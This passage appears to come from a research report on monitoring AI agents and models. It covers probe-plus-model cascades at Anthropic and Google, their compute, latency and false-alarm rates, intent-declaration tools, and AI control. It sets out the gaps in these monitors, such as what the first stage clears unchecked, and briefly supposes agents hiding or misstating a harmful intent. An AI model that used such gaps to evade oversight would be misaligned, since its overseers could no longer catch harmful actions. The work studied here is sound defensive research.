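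However, a harmful action should be among the 10%, so its verdict takes the full 33 seconds. A cascade therefore prevents harm only if the probe's flag pauses the agent while the second monitor runs. The probe's threshold must also be low, because the second monitor doesn't check anything the probe clears.

Anthropic and Google have described cascades for production use. Both cascades are meant to stop people from misusing a model, so their results don't show how well a cascade would detect an agent's own harmful decision.

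Anthropic's system screens for requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains how the system's compute use fell. In an earlier version, the first stage was a language model that used about a third as much compute as the second stage, to which it passed about 10% of exchanges. Screening an exchange therefore took, on average, about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of a second-stage reading, and the first stage accounted for 77% of the total.

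The newer version uses a linear probe as its first stage. The probe takes almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of exchanges, so total compute falls to about 0.055, one-eighth of the earlier version's, which matches the saving Cunningham and colleagues report. The newer version uses about 40 times less compute than their original classifier, which read every exchange, partly because the second-stage model also takes less compute to run.

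In a test on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Some of those flags were presumably correct, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of traffic. Fewer than 1% of the exchanges that the probe passed to the next stage ended in a refusal. The earlier cascade without a probe had a refusal rate of 0.036%, so the probe reduced computation but not refusals.

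The account reports the amount of computation used, not the time in seconds, but one design choice directly affects the delay. The probe produces a score at every token as the answer appears, and a single false spike would block the rest of the answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens in training and use a moving average in operation. With a plain 16-token average, half of a sudden jump in the score shows after eight tokens and all of it after 16. At 50 tokens per second, the averaging adds at most a third of a second.

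*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's cascade for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe decides alone when its score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and a language model decides the cases in between. The cascade had its lowest error rate when the probe passed about 8% of requests to the language model, although the margins of error are wide. One cascade had a lower error rate than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

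The false-alarm rate depended heavily on the kind of harmless request. These are the rates for each monitor on its own:

| Harmless requests | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Questions about computer security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Longer conversations about security | 11.5% | 19.7% |

An operator whose users mostly work in security would therefore see many more false alarms than the figures for ordinary requests suggest. Kramár and colleagues tested monitors that read only the user's input. Such a monitor can raise an alarm before the model writes anything, but it can't detect a decision the model makes while answering.

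Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses a cascade to check actions in its "auto mode". A fast filter clears most tool calls and sends uncertain or risky ones for deeper analysis, according to InfoQ (2026). If the agent keeps attempting blocked actions, the user eventually gets a permission request, much as in Fayyazi and colleagues' policy. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns of a possible "small impact" on the cost and latency of tool calls but gives no figure.

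### Who can use each design

A probe needs to read the monitored model's activations, and steering needs to change them. The model's developer can do both, and so can anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware. A company that rents a closed model over the internet usually can't do either, but it can still run a text monitor on whatever the model returns and hold back tool calls if its own software executes them.

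To work around the lack of access, Fayyazi and colleagues had an open model read another agent's transcript and applied a probe to the open model's activations. With Qwen3.8 as the reader, this detected gpt-oss's violations with an AUROC of 0.86. On τ²-bench transcripts from four closed models, the AUROC was only 0.59, which was not reliably better than chance. The method counts as a text monitor because it uses only the transcript. It should be much faster than a monitor that writes out its reasoning, since the reader only has to process the text.

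An operator without access to activations can also try to make the evidence appear in the text sooner. INTENT-AS-A-TOOL does this by giving the agent a tool for declaring its intent. If the agent declares a harmful plan soon after settling on it, the verbalization lag shrinks, and a monitor can read a short declaration faster than a long chain of thought. The benefit depends on the agent declaring its intent honestly and early, which it might not do. Software could compare each declaration with the tool call that follows, but it could detect a mismatch only after the agent had written the call, so it would have to hold the call until the comparison finished.

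Probes can be hard to deploy even for developers, who have access to activations. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that adding probes to Google's production systems was complex because it affected many parts of the infrastructure. Google DeepMind uses these probes against misuse. The company has also built monitoring systems for its own agents into internal deployments and is still improving their quality, coverage and efficiency. Shah and Farquhar describe a significant investment in chain-of-thought monitoring. If the chain of thought stops being informative, they expect to rely next on AI control, a set of safeguards designed to work even if a model is trying to evade them.

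Besides the probes in its internal monitoring, OpenAI has described a text monitor for its internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. The monitor reviews actions after the agent has taken them, but OpenAI hopes that lower latency will eventually allow it to check them beforehand.
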